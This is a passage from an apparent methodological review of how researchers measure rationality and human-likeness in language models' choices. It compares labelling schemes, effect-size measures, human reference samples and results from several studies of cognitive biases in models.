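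### The size of a bias

Many biases are differences between answers to two versions of a problem, so a model can share a bias with people but have it much more strongly or weakly. Reviews often overlook how strong the bias is. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) gives each bias a tick if a study found it in a model and a cross if the study did not. One tick is for GPT-4's tendency to chase recent demand when deciding how much stock to order, which was significantly stronger than people's.

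The two wealth problems show how much size can matter. In Kahneman and Tversky's original data, 84% of 70 people preferred the sure gain to the gamble, and 69% of 68 people preferred the gamble to the sure loss. The share choosing the sure option therefore fell from 84% to 31%. A common measure of such a change is Cohen's h, named after the psychologist and statistician Jacob Cohen:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

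where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and the angles are in radians. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The formula gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a sample of a given size estimates a share more precisely. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.20, and a rise from 89% to 99% gives 0.48.

| Respondents | Sure option, gain problem | Sure option, loss problem | Change in points | Cohen's h |
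|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1979 | 84% | 31% | 53 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 100 | 3.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Bini and colleagues label the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro human-like and those of Llama 3 70B rational. But the bias of the first three models, measured by h, is nearly three times as large as the human bias, and Llama is closer to people than they are. In percentage points, the three are slightly closer than Llama, differing from the human change by 47 points while Llama differs by 53. They are clearly closer by total variation distance, which averages 0.235 for them over the two problems and 0.425 for Llama. The label is reasonable for the direction of the bias, but it doesn't describe the size, and the ranking of the models depends on the measure.

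A model can also match people's h without matching their choices. If it chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain problem and 16% in the loss problem, its h would be 1.14, the same as people's, but both shares would be 15 points lower than theirs. Researchers therefore need to report the shares along with h.

### Two groups of people and one model

Kahneman and Tversky gave the two wealth problems to different groups, although Bini and colleagues write that the same participants answered both. Kahneman and Tversky therefore never observed any single person making the pair of choices that counts as human-like, the sure gain and then the gamble.

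Their data still limit how common that pair could have been, if the groups were alike and answering one problem would not have affected the other. In the gain problem, 16% of people gambled, and in the loss problem 31% took the sure loss. At most 16 + 31 = 47% of people could have departed from the pair in at least one problem, so at least 53% would have shown it. No more than 69% could have, because only 69% gambled in the loss problem. The other pairs vary accordingly:

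| Gain problem, loss problem | If the human-like pair is as rare as possible | If it is as common as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sure, gamble (human-like) | 53% | 69% |
| Sure, sure (rational) | 31% | 15% |
| Gamble, gamble (other) | 16% | 0% |
| Gamble, sure (other) | 0% | 16% |

So the human-like pair is probably the most common one, and the mistake about the participants does not make the label wrong. But with only about 70 people in each group, the lower bound of 53% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the data do not show that most people would have given that pair of answers. The data also suggest that between 15% and 31% of people would have given the answers that Bini and colleagues call rational.

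Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) provided better evidence in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*. They gave 17 of the original problems, including both wealth problems, to the same 4,098 people in 19 countries, in random order. The difference between the two wealth problems appeared in every country. On average across the 13 pairs of problems they compared, 47% of people's paired choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, 44% fitted both, and 9% fitted neither. So about as many of these paired choices were consistent with expected utility theory as were "human-like" in Bini and colleagues' sense.

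People also don't show all of these biases at once. In *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory* (Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin, 2019), no participant violated expected utility theory in all nine of the ways that prospect theory predicts, and the most common number of violations was two. In Ruggeri and colleagues' data, the most common number was five. A model that gave the most common human answer to every problem would look perfectly human-like on each one, but would be unlike any individual in Millroth and colleagues' sample.

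### Fitted parameters

Researchers can also fit a formula to choices on many problems and compare its parameters between language models and people. The best-known example is loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe a value function that is steeper for losses than for gains. A gain of x is worth x^α and a loss of x is worth −λx^β, where λ measures loss aversion. Among their participants, the median estimate was 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for both exponents.

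A person and a model can give the same answer to a bet and still have different values of λ. Suppose both exponents are 1 and probabilities are not reweighted. Someone then accepts an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 only if 110 is greater than 100λ, so λ must be below 1.1. A person with a λ of 2.25 would reject this bet, and so would models with a λ of 1.2 or 5. If the prize rises to $200, the model with a λ of 1.2 accepts, while the person still refuses. If it rises to $300, the person accepts too, and only the model with a λ of 5 refuses.

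However, a formula can produce an estimate even when it describes the choices badly. A model that rejected every bet because it tended to answer "reject" to any question would appear extremely loss-averse. To rule this out, researchers have to check that the formula predicts choices they did not use to fit it.

Mei and colleagues and Xie and colleagues fitted another parameter, the weight b that a player gives to her own payoff rather than her partner's:

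U = [b × own^r + (1 − b) × partner^r]^(1/r).

A b of 1 is purely selfish and a b of 0 is purely selfless. Xie and colleagues found that a b of about 0.6 best fitted human play and about 0.5 best fitted the chatbots' play. Even this small difference can change the split considerably. If r is ½, a dictator with $100 keeps $69 at a b of 0.6 and $50 at 0.5.

A single average can also hide inconsistency between games. Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money equally in the dictator game, but often offered $90 or more of $100 in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. No single value of b describes that behaviour well. People also vary between games, and by Xie and colleagues' measure they were about as inconsistent as most of the chatbots.

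### Predicting individual choices

A model could match the share of people choosing each option, their biases and their average parameters without being able to tell one person from another. Predicting individuals is harder, and how well a model appears to do it depends on the scoring. If a forecaster knows only that people split 60/40, always guessing the majority's option is right 60% of the time. Guessing at random in the human proportions, as model B does, is right only 52% of the time.

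Researchers can avoid rewarding a model for always predicting the majority's choice by scoring the probability p it gives to the option each person chose. The usual penalty is −ln p. If people split 60/40 between two options, a model that forecasts 60/40 every time gets an average penalty of 0.67, while a model that gives the majority's option a probability of 1 gets an infinite penalty the first time someone chooses the other option.

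In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build Centaur. They collected 160 psychological experiments, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, and rewrote them as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B further on these records so that it gave higher probabilities to the choices people had made. Because each record contains a person's earlier choices, Centaur can adjust its predictions to that person.

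Centaur's average penalty was 0.44 on people whom Binz and colleagues had left out of the training, which corresponds to giving their real choices a typical probability of 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (56%), and existing cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, averaged 0.56 (57%). Binz and colleagues also ran stronger tests than predicting new people in familiar experiments. Centaur predicted choices well when the story around a task changed, when its structure changed, and in areas its training had not covered.

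Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts behaviour but dispute that it is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur specifies no mechanisms of cognition and could in principle be trained to fit any behavioural data, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs cannot show whether a system thinks like a person. It objects that Binz and colleagues assume but do not defend functionalism, the view that cognition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.

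These objections are strong against the claim that Centaur captures human cognition, but weaker against the claim that its answers are human-like. A company forecasting customers' choices may not care how the model produces the forecast. The mechanism matters more when conditions change, because a model that gets human answers in a non-human way may then do worse or better than people would. In 2025, for example, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people usually manage about seven.

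A model can also predict individuals' choices without further training. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, give a model a short profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and ask it to play economic games. They then search for the profiles whose choices come closest to people's. Using 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, they closely matched human behaviour in ten game roles by varying only risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust.

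Jackson and colleagues tested individual prediction on 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. For each person, they left out one game, chose the profile that best fitted the person's play in the other games, and had the model play the missing game with that profile. For almost everyone, the model's predictions compared well with those of machine learning models trained on how other people had played the missing game. They caution that a good fit doesn't establish that the model captures people's motives or reasoning. Their method measures how human-like a model can be with a well-chosen prompt, which may differ greatly from how human-like it is without one.

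### Which humans

All these measures depend on whose answers serve as the reference. Kahneman and Tversky's participants were students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and between 64 and 141 of them answered each problem. Most of their findings have been replicated, but 77% of the effects that Ruggeri and colleagues measured were smaller than in 1979. A model that matched the original effect sizes would therefore tend to exaggerate the biases of people today.

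The most common human answer can change with the sample. One of the 1979 problems offers a 20% chance of winning 4,000 or a 25% chance of winning 3,000. In the original study, 65% chose the larger prize. In Ruggeri and colleagues' study, 51% did, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and the participants from a paid online panel leaned towards the smaller prize. A model that chose the larger prize would therefore match the most common answer in the original study but not in the online panel. Comparisons of models with old experiments all face this problem, which is worst where people were almost evenly divided.

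The human-like answer also depends on the ability of the people whose answers are used as the reference. Stanovich and West found that abler people gave more textbook answers on many reasoning tasks. But when Millroth and colleagues studied choices between gambles, people with higher numerical ability violated expected utility theory more often. Using more numerate people as the reference could therefore make the human-like answer more rational on a logic puzzle and less rational on a gamble.

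## How labelling schemes relate the two properties

After choosing a normative standard and a human reference, researchers must still decide whether an answer can count as both rational and human-like. Bini and colleagues use an exclusive scheme, in which each answer gets exactly one label. They label an answer "rational" if it follows from rational preferences and beliefs, "human-like" if it is irrational and matches the modal human answer (the one people gave most often), and "other" if it is neither.

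The two wealth problems allow four pairs of choices:

| Gain problem, loss problem | Fits expected utility theory | Choices that match most people's | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, sure | yes, if risk-averse | 1 of 2 | rational |
| Sure, gamble | no | 2 of 2 | human-like |
| Gamble, gamble | yes, if risk-seeking | 1 of 2 | other |
| Gamble, sure | no | 0 of 2 | other |

The first and third pairs are equally consistent and equally close to what most people choose, but only the first counts as rational. The "other" share alone doesn't distinguish a consistent risk-seeker from someone who violates expected utility theory in the opposite direction from most people.

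How often a model gets each label also depends on how many answers a question allows. A model that chose at random on the wealth problems would be labelled rational 25% of the time, human-like 25% and "other" 50%. On the even bet to win $110 or lose $100, accepting counts as rational and declining as human-like, so random answers would be labelled human-like 50% of the time, and no valid answer could be "other".

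### An earlier scheme with three labels

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used a similar scheme for puzzles designed to prompt a particular wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave after 60 days, and the question is how long it took to fill half the cave. The correct answer is 59 days. Many people halve 60, so Hagendorff and colleagues labelled "30 days" intuitive and every other wrong answer atypical, including "about 10 days" and evasions such as "a lot".

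They gave 150 new puzzles of this kind to ten OpenAI models, and a random selection of them to each of 455 people. These are the results for some of the models, from the smallest and oldest to the newest:

| Respondent | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
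| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Human-like errors became more common as models got better at understanding the puzzles, then became rare as models learned to solve them. Between curie and davinci-003, the share of intuitive answers rose by 59 points, 49 of which came from atypical answers. Improving a model can therefore make its answers more or less human-like, depending on the kind of mistake it made before. Davinci-003 also gave the intuitive answer much more often than people did, so a high share of human-like errors doesn't mean a model errs as often as people do.

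All of these models are now obsolete, but newer ones still have some human biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. They beat people on Wason's card task in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. But when they estimated how common certain words were, they showed signs of the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

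A model can also give the correct answer by accident. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a 2022 preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues, reports that all but one of the correct answers from babbage and curie came from a single type of puzzle. In one example, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the model must say how long 4 people take to tailor 4. The answer is 7 hours, so a model can get it right by repeating the number that appears most often in the question, which these models tended to do on other tasks too.

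An intuitive answer can also be accidental, and Hagendorff and colleagues checked for this in a second set of questions. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The correct response is to point out that the church is in Barcelona, and the intuitive one is "Antoni Gaudí". If a model gave the intuitive answer, they asked it separately where the church is. If it couldn't answer correctly, they relabelled its original answer atypical, because a model can't overlook a mistake that it lacks the knowledge to detect. Bini and colleagues have no equivalent of this sensible check, since they label only the choice or estimate.

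### Shares that must sum to one

Under an exclusive scheme, the rational share R, the human-like share H and the "other" share O always sum to 1. Any changes in them must therefore sum to zero:

ΔR + ΔH + ΔO = 0.

Any rise in the rational share must equal the combined fall in the human-like and "other" shares. A model that gives no "other" answers therefore cannot become more rational without becoming less human-like. This limit always applies to questions with two possible answers. It is also common on questions with more than two, because the four large models that Bini and colleagues tested gave "other" answers to only a few questions.

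An experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues illustrates the constraint. When they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each puzzle, davinci-003's intuitive share fell by 51 points, from 80% to 29%. The correct share rose by only 23 points, from 5% to 28%, while the atypical share rose by 28, from 15% to 43%. Because other kinds of mistakes replaced more than half of the lost human-like errors, measuring the prompt's success by the fall in those errors would greatly overestimate how much it improved the answers.

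Averages over several questions can be misleading in another way. Suppose a researcher tests a prompt on two questions:

| Invented shares | Rational | Human-like | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, before | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| First question, after | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second question, before | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Second question, after | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Average, before | 10% | 70% | 20% |
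| Average, after | 20% | 70% | 10% |

The prompt made the model less human-like on the first question and more human-like on the second. These effects cancelled out, so the averages show only a shift from "other" answers to rational ones, with no change in the human-like share. Neither question on its own showed the rational share changing while the human-like share stayed fixed.

The constraint also affects comparisons between models. If every model has the same "other" share, the rational and human-like shares have a correlation of exactly −1, whatever the models are like. A negative correlation under an exclusive scheme is therefore weak evidence that rationality and human-likeness conflict.

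Exclusive schemes also cannot label any answer human-like on questions that most people answer correctly, because the most common human answer is then the rational one. A model that always agreed with most people on these questions would be scored 100% rational and 0% human-like. Bini and colleagues avoid this by using questions that psychologists designed to reveal human biases. But their results then describe how models behave on questions where people tend to go wrong, and the models may be much more or less human-like in general.

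Small changes in the human data can also greatly change how a model's answers are labelled when people are almost evenly split, as they were on one of the 1979 problems in Ruggeri and colleagues' replication. Suppose 51% of people make a certain mistake in the original experiment and 49% make it in a replication, while the rest answer correctly. A model that always makes the mistake would go from 100% human-like to 100% "other", although its answers are the same and people's have hardly changed.

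### Two labels per answer

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, used a crossed scheme. They gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology, at a temperature of 0, and recorded whether each answer was correct and whether a person could have given it. They counted both correct answers and common human mistakes as answers a person could have given. If a problem offered only a correct answer and a common mistake, they added a third option that was neither. GPT-3 answered six problems correctly and made a common human mistake on the other six, so all twelve answers counted as human-like.

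This rule counts every correct answer as human-like. An answer can therefore be both correct and human-like, human-like only, or neither, and the human-like share can never be lower than the correct share.

The rule also gives the same label to answers that most people give and answers that few give. One problem asks for the probability that a taxi in an accident was a certain colour. People commonly ignore how many taxis of each colour the city has, but GPT-3 took this into account. Binz and Schulz write that it did so "unlike people", yet the rule still labels its answer human-like. The rule gives the same label to GPT-3's answer about which of two objects switches on a machine, a problem that people also get right.

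Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3 had seen the famous problems in training, so they did not conclude from its perfect score that it could pass as a person. Small changes to the wording produced errors that people would be unlikely to make, which belong in the "neither" box. After reading that 15% of the taxis were blue and 85% green, GPT-3 gave a 20% probability that the one in the accident was black. In Wason's card task, it chose the correct cards when they appeared in the usual order, but chose one wrong card when the order changed.

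Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, adopted the two dimensions and used the models' reasoning to fill the fourth box:

| | Correct final answer | Incorrect final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | sound reasoning | a bias known from studies of people |
| Not human-like | faulty reasoning | any other error, including sound reasoning with the wrong final answer |

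Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave twelve tasks to seven models, ten times each. One task asks whether a large or a small hospital would record more days on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. GPT-4 correctly named the small hospital in all ten runs and reasoned soundly each time. They count all ten answers as human-like, although people typically say that the two hospitals would record about the same number of days. Most people also get many of the other problems wrong. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that people nearly always give either the correct answer or the biased one, so both are human answers.

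This is a reasonable test of whether some person might have given an answer, but not of how many people would. A model that never made a mistake and a model that showed a human bias every time could both be rated 100% human-like. Both would usually be far from the distribution of people's answers, as measured by total variation distance.

The category for correct answers that are not human-like is also odd. People sometimes get things right for bad reasons, so faulty reasoning doesn't make a correct answer less human. In the high school problem, boys make up 65% of the students in one programme and 45% in another, and a class chosen at random is 55% boys. The class is slightly more likely to belong to the second programme, because the share of boys varies a little more between classes in that programme. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each answered correctly in all ten runs, but none of their answers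 counted as human-like. Across all twelve tasks, this problem accounts for 10 of GPT-4's 14 correct but non-human-like answers and 10 of Claude 2's 12.

The reasoning given for a wrong answer can also change its label. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, but people usually think it makes no difference. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give its response as an example of one that is neither correct nor human-like. They probably labelled it this way because the explanation was incoherent. According to the explanation, the contestant will lose by staying and win by switching, yet the outcome is the same either way. An exclusive scheme based only on the choice would label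 the answer human-like.

### The same answers under both schemes

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report their results in enough detail for someone else to relabel them. Under their crossed scheme, the human-like share consists of correct answers with sound reasoning and errors that match a human bias. Under an exclusive scheme, every correct answer is rational, only the human-type errors are human-like, and everything else is "other", including refusals to answer:

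| Model | Correct | Human-like, crossed | Human-like, exclusive | Other, exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 73.3% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.3% | 50.8% | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Bard | 59.2% | 44.2% | 8.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.7% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 61.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.2% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 72.5% |

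The seven models rank differently for human-likeness under the crossed and exclusive schemes, although their answers are the same. GPT-4 falls from first under the crossed scheme to fifth under the exclusive one. GPT-3.5 rises from third to first, and Llama 2 7B from fifth to second. Under the crossed scheme, 83 of GPT-4's 88 human-like answers are correct, while 20 of Llama 2 7B's 23 are mistakes.

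The scheme also changes the correlation between the correct share and the human-like share, which across the seven models is 0.90 under the crossed scheme and −0.08 under the exclusive one. The first figure is high largely because most correct answers count towards both shares. The second is close to zero because the "other" share varies so much, from 15% to 80%, so it doesn't show that the properties are independent. The weakest models often gave answers that were neither correct nor human-like, and the strongest made few mistakes of any kind, so human-type errors were most common in GPT-3.5, which is in between. With only seven models, three of them versions of Llama 2, neither correlation is a reliable guide to models in general.

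The exclusive figures are also minimums, because some errors in the "other" column may match the usual human answer but come with an incoherent explanation, like Llama 2 7B's answer to the Monty Hall problem. GPT-4 would still rank below GPT-3.5 even if all of its mistakes were human-like, since its share would be 19.2% and GPT-3.5's minimum is 21.7%. Llama 2 7B's rank is much less certain, because its share could be anywhere from 16.7% to 77.5%.

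Combining refusals with strange mistakes also makes the "other" share hard to interpret, because a refusal is not a decision. Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 41.7% of its runs, and once declined a question about a bank clerk on the grounds that it contained a harmful stereotype. Excluding the runs without an answer raises the model's correct share from 20% to 34%.

### What each scheme can test

An exclusive scheme can't test whether rationality and human-likeness are separable, because it rules out answers that have both. Binz and Schulz's scheme allows answers that are both, but not answers that are rational but not human-like. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's scheme allows all four combinations, but only by changing what "human-like" means between columns.

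A more consistent crossed scheme would call an answer human-like whenever it matches the most common human answer, whether or not it is correct. On a question that most people get wrong, no answer could then be both human-like and correct, so the scheme would be no different from an exclusive one. On a question that most people get right, the human-like answer would also be the correct one. Researchers can therefore get all four combinations of the two labels only by including both kinds of question.

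A mix of questions would also test more fairly whether the two properties can be separated in the data. Each existing scheme favours one result, because the exclusive scheme lowers the correlation between the two shares and the crossed schemes raise it.

For separability under intervention, it matters which answers a prompt changes. This is how the number of human-like answers changes when a prompt alters a single answer:

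| Change in the answer | Bini and colleagues | Binz and Schulz | Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-type error becomes correct | −1 | 0 | 0 if the reasoning is sound, otherwise −1 |
| Other error becomes correct | 0 | +1 | +1 if the reasoning is sound, otherwise 0 |
| Human-type error becomes other error | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under Binz and Schulz's scheme, correct answers also count as human-like, so a prompt that corrects human biases can never make a model less human-like. If a prompt had led GPT-3 to answer all twelve problems correctly, its correct answers would have risen from six to twelve, and its human-like answers would have stayed at twelve. This would not be evidence that the two properties can be separated, because it follows from the definition. Under an exclusive scheme, the human-like answers would have fallen from six to none. The exclusive scheme is therefore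 the harder test. Under it, a prompt can make a model more rational without making it less human-like only if it replaces "other" answers with rational ones, or if gains and losses of human-like answers cancel out.

Since the choice of scheme can decide the result, researchers should at least report enough for readers to apply a different one:

- how often the model gave each possible answer, or pair of answers, for every question and prompt, with refusals counted separately
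- how many people answered the same question, and what share of them gave each answer
- the normative standard, including any extra assumption such as risk aversion
- the change in both shares after an intervention, with a margin of error for each

The third item matters because the standard is open to dispute. Sacco (2025), in *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*, questions whether abstract rules of rationality are the right benchmark for either people or models. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that anyone who corrects a bias has already chosen a norm. With full counts, readers who reject a study's standard can apply their own, for example by treating answers that gamble twice on the wealth problems as rational.

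## How the two properties vary across questions and models

Bini and colleagues applied their exclusive scheme to twelve models. From each of four companies, they picked a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one:

| Company | Large, recent | Smaller, recent | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Claude 2 (2023) |
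| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (2024) |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B (2024) | Llama 3 8B (2024) | Llama 2 70B (2023) |

Each model answered six preference questions and ten belief questions, with each question asked 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and are obsolete, so the results may not hold for current models.

The design compares newer models with older ones and larger models with smaller ones, but it doesn't fully separate age from size. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro have 5 to 10 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as their predecessors, according to partly unofficial figures that Bini and colleagues quote. Only Meta's large models are the same size in both generations. GPT-4o is also an odd choice for a smaller version of GPT-4, because it came out later, its size is unpublished,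 and it scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge.

### Preference and belief questions

Four of the preference questions have already been described: the two wealth problems, the even bet to win $110 or lose $100, Ellsberg's two urns, and the choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, which the prompt pairs with the same choice 30 days later. The probability-weighting question offers a choice between a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure $5, and another between a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $5. People tend to gamble in the first case, as when they buy a lottery ticket, and take the sure loss in the second, as when they buy insurance. The narrow-framing question asks whether to drive five minutes to save $5, once on a $15 calculator and once on a $125 one. People are more willing to drive for the cheaper calculator, although the saving is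 the same.

These are the labels that the four large models' answers received, out of 100:

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth problems | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | rational 100 |
| $110/$100 bet | rational 100 | human-like 66, rational 34 | human-like 88, rational 12 | rational 100 |
| Probability weighting | rational 92, other 8 | other 100 | other 100 | other 72, rational 28 |
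| Narrow framing | human-like 81, rational 19 | other 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 |
| Two urns | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 |
| Today or tomorrow | rational 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 93, rational 7 |

On probability weighting, every answer from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was "other", meaning neither rational nor human-like, so the category clearly contains more than stray errors. The two models may have treated the question like the wealth problems, where both always took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. That pattern is human-like at even odds, but people tend to do the opposite when the probability is tiny. The label can't confirm this explanation, because gambling both times would presumably also count as "other".

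Claude's answers on narrow framing are harder to interpret. If any consistent pair of answers counts as rational, Claude must have refused to drive for the cheap calculator and agreed to drive for the expensive one, 100 times in a row. If only driving both times counts as rational, Claude may have refused both times, which would be consistent and arguably sensible.

The models did much better on belief questions. All four always avoided the gambler's fallacy, and they always recognised that Linda, a woman described as a committed activist, is more likely to be a bank teller than a bank teller who is also a feminist. GPT-4 was consistently wrong on only one belief question, which was whether 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads or 15 draws from an urn of 100 give a better chance of guessing the majority colour, if each bead is put back before the next draw. Fifteen draws are better because only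 the number of draws matters, but GPT-4 always chose the small urn, as people tend to. Llama 3 70B gave mostly human-like answers to five of the ten questions.

Averaging each model's answers over the questions gives these shares:

| Model | Preference: rational | Preference: human-like | Preference: other | Belief: rational | Belief: human-like | Belief: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 47% | 1% | 85% | 15% | 0% |
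| Claude 3 Opus | 6% | 61% | 33% | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 81% | 17% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39% | 49% | 12% | 51% | 48% | 1% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most rational of the four models on belief questions and the least rational on preference questions, so a single rationality score for each model would be misleading.

The size of the contrast between preference and belief questions depends partly on which standard of rationality is used. All 400 answers about the urns showed ambiguity aversion, which is irrational under expected utility theory but rational under Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. Averaged over the four models, 25% of preference answers are rational and 60% are human-like. Counting ambiguity aversion as rational would change these figures to 41% and 43%. The models would still be much less rational on preference questions than on belief questions, where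 the average is 80%, but most of their preference answers would no longer be human-like.

The 6,400 answers are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all 100 answers got the same label in 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question. The results mainly show how four models respond to sixteen questions, several of which are famous enough to appear often in training data.

### Newer and larger models

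Bini and colleagues used regressions to compare the large recent models with the older ones and with the smaller ones, allowing for differences between companies. The table gives the estimated change in percentage points. The 95% intervals follow from their standard errors, and the last column is the change in "other" answers needed for each row to sum to zero:

| Comparison | Rational | Human-like | Other |
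|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, preference questions | −23 (−46 to 0) | +27 (+3 to +52) | −4 |
| Newer, belief questions | +41 (+16 to +65) | −33 (−53 to −13) | −8 |
| Larger, preference questions | −33 (−51 to −15) | +22 (−4 to +47) | +11 |
| Larger, belief questions | +24 (+6 to +42) | −16 (−30 to −1) | −8 |

Newer models were less rational and more human-like on preference questions, but more rational and less human-like on belief questions. Among Google's models, for example, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

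On preference questions, larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers, but the rise in human-like answers was not significant. This doesn't show that size leaves human-likeness unchanged, because the interval also includes a rise of 47 points. About a third of the lost rational answers seem to have been replaced by "other" answers. For example, Claude 3 Haiku gave mostly rational answers to three preference questions and mostly human-like answers to the other three, while Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four and "other" answers to the other two.

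The intervals are probably too narrow. Bini and colleagues allow for answers to the same question resembling each other, but the usual formula tends to understate uncertainty when there are as few as six questions. The first row is therefore weak evidence, since its interval for rational answers barely excludes zero. The results for belief questions are stronger.

Results also differed by company. On preference questions, Google's models were 23 points less likely than OpenAI's to answer rationally and 17 points more likely to give the human-like answer. On belief questions, Meta's models were 25 points less likely than OpenAI's to be rational and 21 points more likely to be human-like. These gaps are about as large as many of the effects of model age and size, so one could learn little about either effect by comparing two models from different companies.

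### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues also tested the six models that could read charts on two tasks closer to real financial decisions. The first comes from a 2023 experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which people forecast a series that follows the rule

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of 20 and ρ, the persistence, is the share of the last value that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. Someone who forecasts 25 behaves as if ρ were 0.5. By comparing a model's forecasts with the latest values in this way, Bini and colleagues estimated its perceived persistence. They used six true values of ρ between 0 and 1, with 100 simulated series for each and five rounds of forecasts per series.

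People overestimate persistence, especially when it is low. The three smaller models made the same mistake when forecasting one step ahead, while the three large ones came close to the true values. This matches the finding that larger models have more rational beliefs.

However, the large models' perceived persistence was also too high when they forecast five steps ahead. The best five-step forecast is ρ⁵ times the latest value, which is almost zero in the example, whereas a perceived persistence of 0.8 would give 16. People's longer forecasts are also more biased than their short ones. In a third version, Bini and colleagues told the large models what kind of process produced the series, and the models' one-step forecasts became more biased. The same information had made no difference to people's forecasts. A model can therefore be rational in one version of a task and biased in another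 that requires the same understanding of persistence.

The second task comes from a 2022 experiment by Bose and colleagues. Each model saw charts of 1,000 real stocks, four times each, and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each stock. Bose and colleagues had used an algorithm that predicts which parts of a chart catch the eye, and averaged each stock's daily returns with more weight on the eye-catching days. People invest more when this average, called visual salience, is higher. These are the estimated effects of visual salience on the share that the models invested:

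| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | −0.011 | 0.000 | −0.030 |
| Difference between larger and smaller | +0.009 | +0.017 | +0.023 |
| Larger model | −0.002 | +0.017 | −0.008 |

The difference is positive for all three companies and significant for Anthropic and Google, so Bini and colleagues conclude that the larger models are more human-like. But the last row, which is the sum of the first two, is clearly positive only for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 hardly responded to visual salience, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still leaned slightly the opposite way from people, so both were closer to people than their smaller versions were but still did not behave as people do. Because there is no agreed correct amount to invest, this task is much better evidence about human-likeness than about rationality.

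### Whether human feedback explains the pattern

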